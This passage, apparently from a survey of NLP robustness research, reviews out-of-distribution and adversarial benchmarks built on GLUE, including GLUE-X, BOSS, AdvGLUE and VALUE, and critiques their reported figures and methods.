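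The link between ID and OOD accuracy is looser on MRPC than on other tasks, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a small test set could be the reason. MRPC's validation set, which supplies the ID scores, has only 408 pairs, while the OOD data have more than 400,000 Quora pairs and almost 17,000 pairs of tweets. An accuracy of 88 per cent on the validation set has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the seven best models are within 1.4 points of one another. QQP's validation set is large, but all 19 models score between 88.6 and 90.6 on it, so a link would be hard to detect.

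### Design against size

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's architecture affects its robustness more than its number of parameters does. They cite the T5 models, whose relative drops are 17.0, 18.5 and 18.6 per cent although the largest has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. The drops for RoBERTa's two sizes are also close, at 18.5 and 19.4 per cent.

The ELECTRA family does not follow this pattern. Performance drops by 16.3 per cent for the large model, 21.1 for the base model and 20.2 for the small one. This 4.8-point range is slightly wider than the range among the seven large models of different families, from 16.3 for ELECTRA-large to 21.0 for BERT-large.

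Model size does not fully explain the differences in out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. ELECTRA-large and BERT-large have almost the same number of parameters, 334 and 335 million, but their OOD scores differ by 8.8 points. GPT2-large has 774 million parameters and scores lower than RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million. ALBERT-base, with 12 million, scores within half a point of BERT-large. Within every family that has more than one size, however, the larger model has the higher OOD score, and going from base to large adds four points on average.

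RoBERTa-large scores 5.8 points higher than BERT-large on the out-of-distribution data, although the two have the same network design. Some of the difference between model families must therefore come from pretraining, so "architecture" is a misleading name for what separates them. GLUE-X cannot separate the effects of pretraining and architecture because it used existing pretrained models that differ in several ways at once.

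Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between generative models such as T5 and GPT-2, which produce text, and discriminative models such as BERT, which are mainly used to label it. This is consistent with the first table, where T5 is near the top and GPT-2 near the bottom.

### The words that models rely on

To look for causes of the fall, Yang and colleagues compared the words that influence a model's predictions with the words that people consider important. Two people read 6,000 texts each from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon and marked only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that justified the label. Their markings agreed well, with F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.87.

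For the models, the researchers masked a short phrase of up to three words and measured how much the score for the correct label fell:

importance of a phrase = average of (score with the phrase − score without it)

The average is over texts that contain the same phrase. In "This movie was so unbelievably bad", masking "movie" should barely affect a good model's output, while masking "bad" should affect it a lot.

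The overlap with people's choices was low for every model. On the reviews, the F1 score ranged from 20.5 for ELECTRA-small to 11.5 for RoBERTa-large, the third-best model on GLUE-X overall. On inference, measured against human explanations for SNLI, the scores were higher and closer together, from 30.9 to 35.0, and RoBERTa-large ranked second. Yang and colleagues treat the overlap as a measure of a model's trustworthiness and attribute RoBERTa-large's change in rank to the datasets.

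The F1 scores are low partly because the method selects so many words. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of words selected to words that people marked, which for ELECTRA-small on the reviews is 42.5 / 15.2, or 2.8. Even a selection that contained every marked word would have an F1 of only about 53 if it were 2.8 times as long as what people marked. Overlap also does not explain robustness. ELECTRA-small has the highest overlap on reviews and an SST-2 OOD score of 89.4, while RoBERTa-large has the lowest overlap and scores 93.1.

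### Training the classifier first

Fine-tuning normally changes the whole network. In linear probing, the developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only the small classifier on top. Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) trains the classifier first, then the whole network. LP-FT came from image recognition, where researchers had found that full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing when the test images differ greatly from the training images.

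Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuning, linear probing, and linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT), using RoBERTa-base on MNLI. Linear probing did badly on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, unlike in image recognition. LP-FT did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on the out-of-distribution data. They suggest that frozen features are not good enough for language tasks because these are more complex than image tasks.

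Linear probing clearly failed, but the small advantage of LP-FT was measured on only one model and one task, and a change of random seed could produce a difference of that size. If most of the drop on MNLI comes from SICK's labels, better training can do little to reduce it, because a model cannot learn a labelling rule that is missing from its training data.

### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Yang and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, both now long out of date, without fine-tuning them: text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3, and gpt-3.5-turbo, which they call GPT-3.5. They used 1,000 test instances per task, and each prompt contained one random GLUE example for each label.

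| Model | ID score | OOD score | Fall in points | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 76.5 | 65.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.4 | 66.9 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
| ELECTRA-large | 89.2 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 16.3 |

The paper compares a drop of 11.5 for the GPT models with drops of 7.82 per cent for people and 16.33 per cent for ELECTRA-large, but the GPT figures are differences in points and the others are relative drops. In relative terms, GPT-3.5 lost 14.7 per cent, less than any of the 19 fine-tuned models but only 1.6 points less than ELECTRA-large. The conclusion that people lost much less than the models still holds.

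An error in the other direction makes GPT-3.5 look closer to ELECTRA-large than it was. In the appendix of their preprint, Yang and colleagues give ELECTRA-large an average of 69.68 and a drop of 21.87 per cent, but the eight scores in the same row average 74.7. The published version corrects the table, but the text beside it still gives 69.68 and describes GPT-3.5 as only slightly behind. GPT-3.5 averaged 66.9, almost eight points behind, which would put it between ELECTRA-base and GPT2-large. It did beat ELECTRA-large on SST-2, with 95.9.

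Yang and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results because the models may have seen the test datasets during training, and because comparing prompted models with fine-tuned ones is unfair. The prompted models were not fine-tuned on GLUE's training data, so they had little chance to learn patterns specific to it, yet they also lost 11.5 points on the outside data. GPT-3.5's Matthews correlation fell from 55.0 on CoLA to 30.8 on Grammar Test. These falls suggest that the outside datasets are harder or follow different rules, and that much of ELECTRA-large's 14.6-point fall would occur even without overfitting to GLUE. This evidence is not conclusive, because if the GPT models saw GLUE's labelled data in training, their in-distribution scores would be too high and their falls too large.

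### Later uses of the benchmark

Other researchers have used GLUE-X mainly to test new methods. Qiu and colleagues tested a fine-tuning method that sorts the neurons in some layers into 64 groups and switches on only the 16 or 32 groups that respond most strongly to each input. With BERT-large, the average GLUE score rose from 84.4 to 85.1. Scores on the out-of-distribution data varied so much between seeds that the researchers compared nine methods by average rank, where lower is better. The new method ranked 4.37 with BERT-large, compared with 4.86 for ordinary LoRA, and 3.88 with GPT2-XL, compared with 5.61.

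In their follow-up, Yang and colleagues added ELECTRA-large's answer and confidence to the prompt of a larger language model such as ChatGPT. Over the 15 out-of-distribution datasets, ChatGPT alone averaged 66.7, ELECTRA-large 79.9 and the combination 80.1. ChatGPT overrode ELECTRA-large on 3 per cent of the examples, and in 58 per cent of those cases it corrected a wrong answer. The combination therefore scored only 0.2 points higher than ELECTRA-large alone, and almost all of its improvement over ChatGPT came from repeating ELECTRA-large's answers.

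The reported gain over ELECTRA-large is larger for Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, at 76.8 to 79.1. This is hard to reconcile with the reported share of answers that Llama 2 changed, only 0.5 per cent, which could raise accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Nearly all the gain comes from the MRPC sample on which ELECTRA-large scored 37.6.

The follow-up also lists a human score of 86.8 among the OOD results, although that score comes from GLUE's own test data. Comparing it with the models' OOD scores exaggerates the human lead, since the annotators in GLUE-X scored 80.1 on the OOD data.

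Yang and colleagues opened a public leaderboard and planned to maintain GLUE-X continuously, but there is little sign that they did. In November 2025, the code page by Zhang and colleagues still cited the 2022 preprint and showed no results for newer models. Both later studies reported their scores in their own papers.

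## Other tests on naturally different text

GLUE contains two out-of-distribution tests, one in MNLI and one in CoLA, and models' scores drop far less on them than on GLUE-X. Other researchers have fine-tuned models on GLUE's tasks, or on similar ones, and tested them on text from other sources. Their results range from no drop to scores no better than guessing, and most of that variation comes from the choice of test data.

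### The out-of-distribution parts of GLUE

Most systems do almost as well on MNLI's mismatched half, whose five genres are absent from the training set, as on its matched half.

| System | Matched | Mismatched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, hypothesis only | 53.9 | 52.3 | 1.6 |
| ESIM, 2017 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 0.2 |
| BERT-large, 2018 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 0.8 |
| XLNet, July 2019 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 0.5 |
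| RoBERTa, July 2019 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 0.6 |
| Turing NLR v5, by January 2022 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 0.2 |

ESIM was the strongest system in the original MNLI experiments by Williams and colleagues, and the last three rows come from the GLUE leaderboard. Each half has about 9,800 pairs, so the difference between two scores of about 86 per cent has a standard error of 0.5 points. No system that reads both sentences has a gap as large as two standard errors. All the gaps are in the same direction, but the systems answered the same questions, so a mismatched half that happened to be slightly harder would produce that pattern.

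The gap is small because the halves differ in little besides the genre of their premises. Williams and colleagues used the same procedure for every genre, so the hypotheses are similar in style and the labels follow the same rules. The cues in the hypotheses also carry over, since a fastText classifier that reads only the hypotheses scores just 1.6 points lower on the mismatched half.

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained BERT-base only on MNLI's telephone conversations and found that it did about as well on two genres it hadn't trained on. It scored 81.4 per cent on other telephone conversations, 82.3 on letters and 80.8 on face-to-face conversations. Yuan and colleagues left MNLI's mismatched half out of BOSS because they found it too similar to the matched half, while Yang and colleagues count it as one of GLUE-X's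 three outside datasets for MNLI.

CoLA's test set combines sentences from publications that also appear in the training data with sentences from publications that don't. Wang and colleagues report one score for both groups, so the GLUE leaderboard doesn't show whether later systems do worse on the unfamiliar publications. The best early model, from Warstadt and colleagues, scored 0.06 lower in Matthews correlation on those publications, but each group has only about 530 sentences, so the gap is no larger than its standard error.

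### Changes in the text and changes in the labels

MNLI's two halves differ in their text but not in their labelling rules. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, make this distinction part of a scheme for classifying such tests, which they applied to 619 experiments from 449 papers. If x is a text and y its label, the probability of meeting the two together is

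p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(x) is the probability of encountering text x, and p(y | x) is the probability that text x has label y. A covariate shift changes only p(x). The move from MNLI's matched half to its mismatched half is an example, and a model that has really learned inference can handle it without learning anything else.

Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y | x). Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. In GLUE, MRPC and QQP differ in this way because their annotators followed different standards. Their texts also differ, so moving between them is strictly a full shift, in which both p(x) and p(y | x) change.

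A low score means something different in each case. Understanding English is not enough for a model to determine which standard Quora's labellers used. Hupkes and colleagues point out that if the same example has contradictory labels in training and testing, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation. Developers can train the model further on the new labels, or add a marker to the input that identifies the domain. With a marker showing that the text is about mascara, for example, a model can learn that "it doesn't run" is praise.

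In practice the two kinds of shift are hard to separate. Researchers commonly treat a change of domain as a covariate shift. Hupkes and colleagues do the same when the task stays the same, though they note that a new domain can also change the labels. By that convention, the move from CoLA to GLUE-X's Grammar Test could count as a change of text alone, even though school exams and linguistics papers have different standards for what is an error.

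Authors use these terms differently. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "label shift" for a change in the class proportions and "concept shift" for a change in the labelling rule. QQP has a label shift in this sense, because its test set has a smaller share of duplicates than its training set.

### Pretrained transformers and older networks

Hendrycks and colleagues studied whether pretrained transformers, the attention-based networks that include BERT and its successors, handle new text better than older networks do. The study used four sentiment datasets (SST-2, IMDB, Yelp and Amazon), along with STS-B, MNLI and the reading task ReCoRD. The researchers either split a dataset by source or topic, such as Yelp reviews by type of restaurant, or paired two similar datasets. They tested 13 models, including networks that start from word vectors.

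The table shows the score on the training source, then on the other source. The STS-B figures are Pearson correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies. An LSTM processes a text word by word, while a ConvNet processes short stretches of words. Both use word2vec word vectors here.

| Trained on → tested on | LSTM | ConvNet | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
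| STS-B: image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| STS-B: video captions → image captions | 85.9 → 45.6 | 85.0 → 54.3 | 92.4 → 85.8 | 93.9 → 86.8 | 94.9 → 90.4 |
| STS-B: headlines → news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| STS-B: news sentences → headlines | 46.7 → 10.3 | 49.8 → 23.7 | 78.8 → 73.0 | 81.6 → 71.7 | 86.8 → 83.9 |
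| SST-2 → IMDB | 87.5 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |

On STS-B, the transformers' scores drop far less than those of the other models. Averaged over the four pairings, the LSTM loses 46 points, the ConvNet 34, BERT-base 8 and RoBERTa 6. GLUE's STS-B score does not measure these drops, because the task's training and test sets combine the same sources.

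The advantage is much smaller on film reviews. From SST-2 to IMDB, the ConvNet and BERT-base each lose just over four points, and BERT-large loses more than five. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (2022) later compared the same kinds of model on SST-2 and IMDB.

Some shifts barely affected the transformers. On Yelp, their accuracy changed by less than three points when they were trained on reviews of one type of restaurant and tested on another. On Amazon, BERT-base transferred well between men's, women's and baby clothing, but it did poorly when it was trained on baby clothing and tested on music.

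Hendrycks and colleagues also found that larger models were not always more robust. BERT-large lost 11 points on average over the STS-B pairings, three more than BERT-base, and the larger ALBERT models did not close the gap either. In GLUE-X, by contrast, the larger model in every family has the higher out-of-distribution score. The two findings are partly compatible, because a model can lose more points and still score higher on the new data, as BERT-large does on both film-review pairings. On STS-B, BERT-large averages 78.2 against 79.6 for BERT-base, but this is weak evidence that size does harm, because the test sets are small and there is only one figure per model.

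More varied pretraining text seems to help more reliably. RoBERTa loses fewer points than BERT-large on all six pairings in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to its larger and more diverse pretraining data, although its longer training may also have helped. DistilBERT was less robust than BERT.

When a model scores lower on a new test, part of the drop may only mean that the new test is harder. BERT-base trained on headlines drops 17.1 points when tested on news sentences, but it is only 8.9 points behind a BERT-base trained on news sentences, which scores 78.8. In the opposite direction, the model trained on news sentences drops 5.8 points when tested on headlines, but it is 14.0 points behind the model trained on headlines. Which direction looks harder therefore depends on the measure. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) recommends the comparison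 with a model trained on the target data when the difficulty of that data limits what any model can score, as with challenge sets. GLUE-X reports only the drop from the original test to the new one, so its figures also include differences in difficulty.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether SST-2 classifiers could recognise unfamiliar text, which would allow a model to warn its user. They gave the classifiers text from five unrelated sources, such as newsgroup posts, and flagged any text on which a classifier had low confidence. They set the threshold to flag 95 per cent of the unrelated texts, then measured how many film reviews were also flagged. The averages were 92 per cent for the LSTM, 43 per cent for RoBERTa and 31 per cent for BERT-large, compared with 95 per cent for flagging at random.

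### How BOSS chose its datasets

Yuan and colleagues thought earlier tests, including GLUE-X, were too easy, so they built BOSS. It has five tasks, of which only sentiment analysis and NLI overlap with GLUE. Each task has one training dataset and three out-of-distribution test datasets.

| Task | Training data | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST |
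| Detecting toxic comments | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen |
| NLI | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI |
| Finding names in text | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT |
| Marking the answer to a question in a passage | SQuAD | AdvQA, NewsQA, SearchQA |

The choice for NLI illustrates the procedure. Yuan and colleagues started with eight datasets and picked MNLI for training because it is large, varied and has all three labels. They then measured how similar each of the other seven is to MNLI, using only the premises, and how well a T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI did on it. (They describe this model as T5-large in one place and T5-base in another.)

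| Dataset | Source | Similarity to MNLI | Accuracy | In BOSS | In GLUE-X's MNLI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Image captions | 47.4 | 87.3 | no | yes |
| BioNLI | Biomedical abstracts | 2.3 | 77.6 | no | no |
| DocNLI | News and Wikipedia | 34.9 | 75.7 | no | no |
| CB | Newspapers, books, conversation | 68.1 | 63.4 | no | no |
| WANLI | Machine-written pairs based on MNLI | 85.2 | 63.3 | yes | no |
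| ContractNLI | Legal contracts | 3.6 | 37.1 | yes | no |
| ANLI | Pairs written to fool a model | 16.3 | 36.2 | yes | no |

Yuan and colleagues dropped SNLI and CB for being too similar to MNLI but kept WANLI, the most similar of all, reasoning that a dataset based on MNLI is bound to resemble it. The three datasets they chose have the lowest scores of the seven. The model averages 45.5 on those three and 62.9 on all seven, against 89.4 on MNLI itself, so the selection raises the average fall from 26 points to 44. Similarity of text is a poor guide to difficulty here. BioNLI has almost nothing in common with MNLI, but the model does better on it than on WANLI, partly because BioNLI has only two labels.

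T5-base averaged 73.8 and T5-large 76.4 on GLUE-X's out-of-distribution data for MNLI. A similar model with the same training data thus loses about three times as many points in BOSS as in GLUE-X, mostly because the datasets differ.

The sentiment tests differ just as much. Models lose only 2.7 points on average on GLUE-X's reviews. In BOSS, models train on Amazon reviews, and T5 falls from 90.9 to 75.2 on SST, 49.9 on SemEval and 47.4 on DynaSent. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), DynaSent was built with adversarial methods to produce examples that mislead ordinary sentiment models. BOSS also adds a neutral label, which for Amazon means three stars. A three-star review often mixes praise with complaints, whereas a neutral sentence elsewhere may express no opinion, so some of the fall may come from the label's different meaning.

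Several BOSS datasets test more than a change of source. ContractNLI's premises average about 1,700 words, compared with 19 in MNLI. Two models without NLI fine-tuning both scored exactly 46.29 on ContractNLI, probably because they gave every pair the same label. The fine-tuned model scored lower, at 37.1. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments from the training source.

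### Robustness methods against plain fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to test five methods meant to make models more robust. EDA adds training examples with randomly changed words. FreeLB adds small disturbances to the input. Focal loss gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly, and label smoothing discourages fully confident predictions. The fifth method combines the model with a second model that captures a known bias.

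None of them was a clear improvement on plain fine-tuning. FreeLB was the best, with higher scores on 9 of the 15 outside datasets.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning, ID | Plain fine-tuning, OOD average | FreeLB, OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 87.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Finding names in text | 79.9 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
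| Marking answers | 93.1 | 50.8 | 51.9 |

Plain fine-tuning lost 33.8 points on average, and FreeLB recovered 0.9 of them. EDA seriously damaged NLI performance, cutting accuracy on MNLI itself from 89.4 to 65.6. A random edit can easily reverse the relation between two sentences, for example by deleting "not", while the label stays the same. The combination with a biased model did worst, although one of its results must be a misprint. Yuan and colleagues give 17.79 per cent for both ContractNLI and WANLI, but WANLI has 5,000 test pairs, so any accuracy on it must be a multiple of 0.02 per cent.

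Prompted models do better than fine-tuned ones on most of BOSS's outside datasets, though worse on the training sources.

*SAFT* (2024) reports more success with a method that trains only a small share of a model's weights. On BOSS, with T5 and DeBERTa models, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on out-of-distribution data for all five tasks and LoRA for four. Ordinary fine-tuning usually came first or second on data from the training source. The comparison uses the best out-of-distribution results, which favours a method with several settings to choose from.

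More recent experiments with fine-tuned NLI models, such as the 2026 study that introduced UNMASK, have often used HANS, which does not measure performance on naturally different text.

### Whether the ID score predicts the OOD score

If a higher in-distribution score always brought a higher out-of-distribution score, developers could simply keep improving on GLUE. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this holds to a remarkable degree for images. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on its own kind of data against its accuracy on another. On most pairs of datasets the models lie close to a straight line:

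Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. It is 0 for an accuracy of 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about 2 for 97.7 per cent, so it stretches the scale near the top. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model that scores 84 per cent on its own data scores 69 per cent on the other data, and one that scores 97.7 per cent drops to 93 per cent. The gap shrinks from 15 points to about four, even though the line is straight on the probit scale.

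The fit was almost perfect for the image collection CIFAR-10 and a new version of it, with an R² of 0.997 over 1,060 models (1 would be a perfect line). It was 0.984 for satellite photographs from different years and regions. Changing the amount of training data, the length of training or the model's settings moved models along the line. The main exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where models with 95 per cent accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent at a new one.

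Similar results exist for text. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) took models trained on SQuAD's Wikipedia passages and tested them on passages from other sources. Scores on SQuAD predicted scores on the new passages well, though average scores fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People did much better than the trend for models predicted, so the new questions were not simply harder. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) also found that models of many designs and sizes followed one consistent trend.

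In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17. They froze all but the last layer of ten pretrained image networks and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 models. Among models from the same pretrained network, accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to rise with further training while accuracy at the new one fell. The pattern became much clearer when they trained another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed the classifiers to rely on different features. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

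Teney and colleagues explain the inverse pattern by features that predict the label in one setting but mislead in another, such as the background of a photograph. They prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature lowers the error on familiar data and, if the shift is large enough, raises it on new data. Earlier studies could miss the pattern because they often kept only the version of each model with the best in-distribution score. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for ten epochs and plotted all the pretrained networks together, the pattern disappeared from their own data.

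The two findings are compatible because Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy varied widely, while Teney and colleagues compared near-identical ones. Both patterns occur with GLUE. GLUE and GLUE-X rank 19 quite different models in nearly the same order, but McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT scored almost equally on MNLI and very differently on HANS. GLUE-X could not have detected an inverse pattern within one model's training, because Yang and colleagues kept only the version of each model that did best on GLUE's validation data. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, though they admit that nobody knows how common inverse cases are.

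NLI is the GLUE task where a simple linear relationship between ID and OOD scores is most doubtful. Teney and colleagues found an inverse relationship in another team's results on three NLI benchmarks, but a positive one in the same team's question-answering results, where the shifts were milder. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training length, the number of examples and the number of trainable weights. For sentiment and most of their other tasks, ID and OOD scores rose together. For NLI the points formed a V, in which the OOD score first fell as the MNLI score rose and then recovered. Yuan and colleagues suggest that mid-scoring models learn to detect shared words and that better ones get past this shortcut. The evidence for the V is not strong, because they removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines, and on ANLI the whole curve lies between about 28 and 38 per cent, close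 to guessing.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features that a model can use to fit them, are also enough to make ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions. The paper proves a lower bound on a linear classifier's OOD error under these conditions. MNLI may meet both conditions, since it has disputed labels and surface cues in its hypotheses, but the proof does not cover networks like BERT.

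## Tests that rewrite GLUE sentences

The outside datasets in GLUE-X and BOSS differ from GLUE in topic, length, style and often labelling rules, so a low score on them has many possible causes. Other tests change only the wording of GLUE's own sentences and keep the labels. If a model labels the original correctly and the rewritten version wrongly, the edit caused the error. This holds only if the original label is still correct after the edit, and automatic edits often make it wrong.

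### Adversarial GLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents AdvGLUE, a test set of 4,978 examples altered to mislead models. Developers fine-tune a model on GLUE's normal training data, then test it on the altered examples. AdvGLUE covers SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI. It leaves out CoLA because no well-defined automatic attacks exist for it, and WNLI because it has too little data.

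An attack is a method of altering a text to make a model give a wrong answer. AdvGLUE uses 14 attacks in three groups.

| Kind of change | Method | Example | Correct label | Models' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Misspell important words or swap them for similar ones | A film's force seems to "bybble up" (originally "bubble up") | Positive | Negative |
| Sentence-level | Rephrase a sentence or add irrelevant text | "and true is true" added to the end of a hypothesis | Entailment | Contradiction |
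| Human-written | Use examples or templates that people wrote | "this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" | Positive | Negative |

A typical word-level program ranks the words of a sentence by how much the model's answer depends on them, then tries substitutes for the most important words until the answer changes. One program considers up to 50 substitutes per word, chosen by how similar their word vectors are to the original word's. The programs in AdvGLUE started from GLUE's validation examples and attacked three fine-tuned systems: BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models.

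The human-written examples make up 15 per cent of the test set. They come from existing collections such as ANLI rather than from rewritten GLUE sentences, so a low score on them cannot be attributed to an edit.

### How many edits survived the checks

Wang, Xu and colleagues kept an automatic edit only if it fooled all three target systems, and they dropped word-level edits that changed more than 15 per cent of the words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining example. To qualify, workers had to get at least 85 per cent right in a training round on ordinary GLUE examples. An example stayed in the benchmark if at least four of the five gave it the original label.

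The table shows what happened to the word-level edits that fooled the first model they targeted. Each figure is a percentage of those edits, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of edits that people rejected, out of those they saw.

| Task | Did not fool all three systems | Changed too many words | Workers disagreed | Workers chose another label | Kept | Rejected by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
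| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 53 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 71 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 58 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 70 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 68 |

Of the edits that people judged, between 53 and 71 per cent changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Wang, Xu and colleagues say that around 90 per cent of the edits do so, but their own breakdown does not support that. Most of the discarded edits failed an automatic filter, and an edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be valid.

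Even that range somewhat overstates the damage, because the four-out-of-five rule is strict. The same workers were right 80 per cent of the time on unedited MNLI examples and 89 per cent of the time on unedited SST-2 examples. If their errors were independent, the rule would reject about a quarter of the unedited MNLI examples and about 9 per cent of the unedited SST-2 examples. The remaining difference is large.

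Some invalid examples passed the human check. In one QQP example that Wang, Xu and colleagues give, the original questions ask about learning martial arts at 26 and at 24, so they are not duplicates. The edit changes 26 to 24, so the two questions now ask the same thing. The label is still "not equivalent", however, and the models' answer of "equivalent" counts as an error.

### Scores on AdvGLUE

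The GLUE column below is the average score on the five tasks' public validation data. The other columns are AdvGLUE scores, with the two halves of MNLI and the two QQP metrics averaged.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 92.7 | 60.9 | 57.9 | 55.4 | 79.0 | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 48.0 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 44.4 |
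| T5-large | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 43.7 | 62.8 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.4 | 50.2 | 58.5 | 45.2 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 49.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.2 | 41.7 | 58.6 | 17.4 | 23.0 | 57.5 | 51.9 |
| BERT-large | 85.8 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 27.9 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 27.2 |

Every model loses more than 30 points, and BERT-large does worse than random guessing on all five tasks. BERT-large's low scores are largely due to how the test set was built. Of the automatic edits, Wang, Xu and colleagues kept only those that had caused BERT and RoBERTa to make errors, so another copy of BERT is bound to do badly on them.

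The attack success rates reported by Wang, Xu and colleagues are a better guide to how easily a valid edit fools a model. The success rate is the share of a model's correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. Averaged over eight automatic attacks, it ranged from 42 per cent on QQP to 71 per cent on RTE. When they counted only the edits that passed every check, it fell to between 2 and 7 per cent. The lower range leaves out valid edits that fooled only one or two of the three systems, so the true rate lies between the two ranges.

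ELECTRA-large has the highest GLUE score in the table and ranks first on GLUE-X's unedited text, but it ranks fifth of six on AdvGLUE. Doing well on new text and withstanding adversarial edits seem to be partly separate abilities.

Misspellings did the least harm to DeBERTa-large, which got 75 per cent of the sentences with misspellings right. It got 47 per cent right when the edit added irrelevant text and 23 per cent on the ANLI pairs. Special training methods helped little. FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's score by 0.3 points, and SMART raised it by 3.5 points but lowered BERT-large's by 3.4.

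### Other studies of automatic edits

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) counts an edit as valid if it preserves the class label of the original text. For *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, five people labelled each of 5,581 edited texts. Only 67.6 per cent kept their original label. In one case, a program replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", turning a complaint into praise.

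*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) asked crowdworkers whether single word swaps preserved the meaning. They tended to disagree, although the papers proposing the attacks had suggested otherwise. Differently worded questions may explain part of the conflict. According to *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), earlier studies often asked people only how similar two texts were. It recommends asking whether the edit preserves the meaning, and accepting the edit only if the average answer is at least "agree".

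Better programs may not solve the problem, because good word swaps are hard to find. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who tried to fool a classifier under explicit validity rules produced edits of about the same quality as the programs, but they needed only a handful of attempts, while a program might need thousands.

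These findings weaken earlier claims that pretrained models are fragile, at least where those claims relied on an unchecked success rate. That rate counts every changed answer as an error, but a model should change its answer when "amateurish" becomes "enthusiastic". Claims about defences have the same flaw, because a training method can lower the success rate by making a model ignore words that matter.

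### VALUE and African American English

GLUE's text is almost all standard American English. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) rewrote it to test how well models handle African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which nearly 33 million people speak. They wrote rules for 11 AAVE features that linguists have documented, and a program inserts each feature where the grammar allows it.

| Feature | Standard American English | AAVE |
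|---|---|---|
| Dropped "are" or "is" | We are better than before | We better than before |
| Uninflected verb | She studies linguistics | She study linguistics |
| Double negative | He doesn't have a camera | He don't have no camera |
| "It's" for "there is" | There is some milk in the fridge | It's some milk in the fridge |

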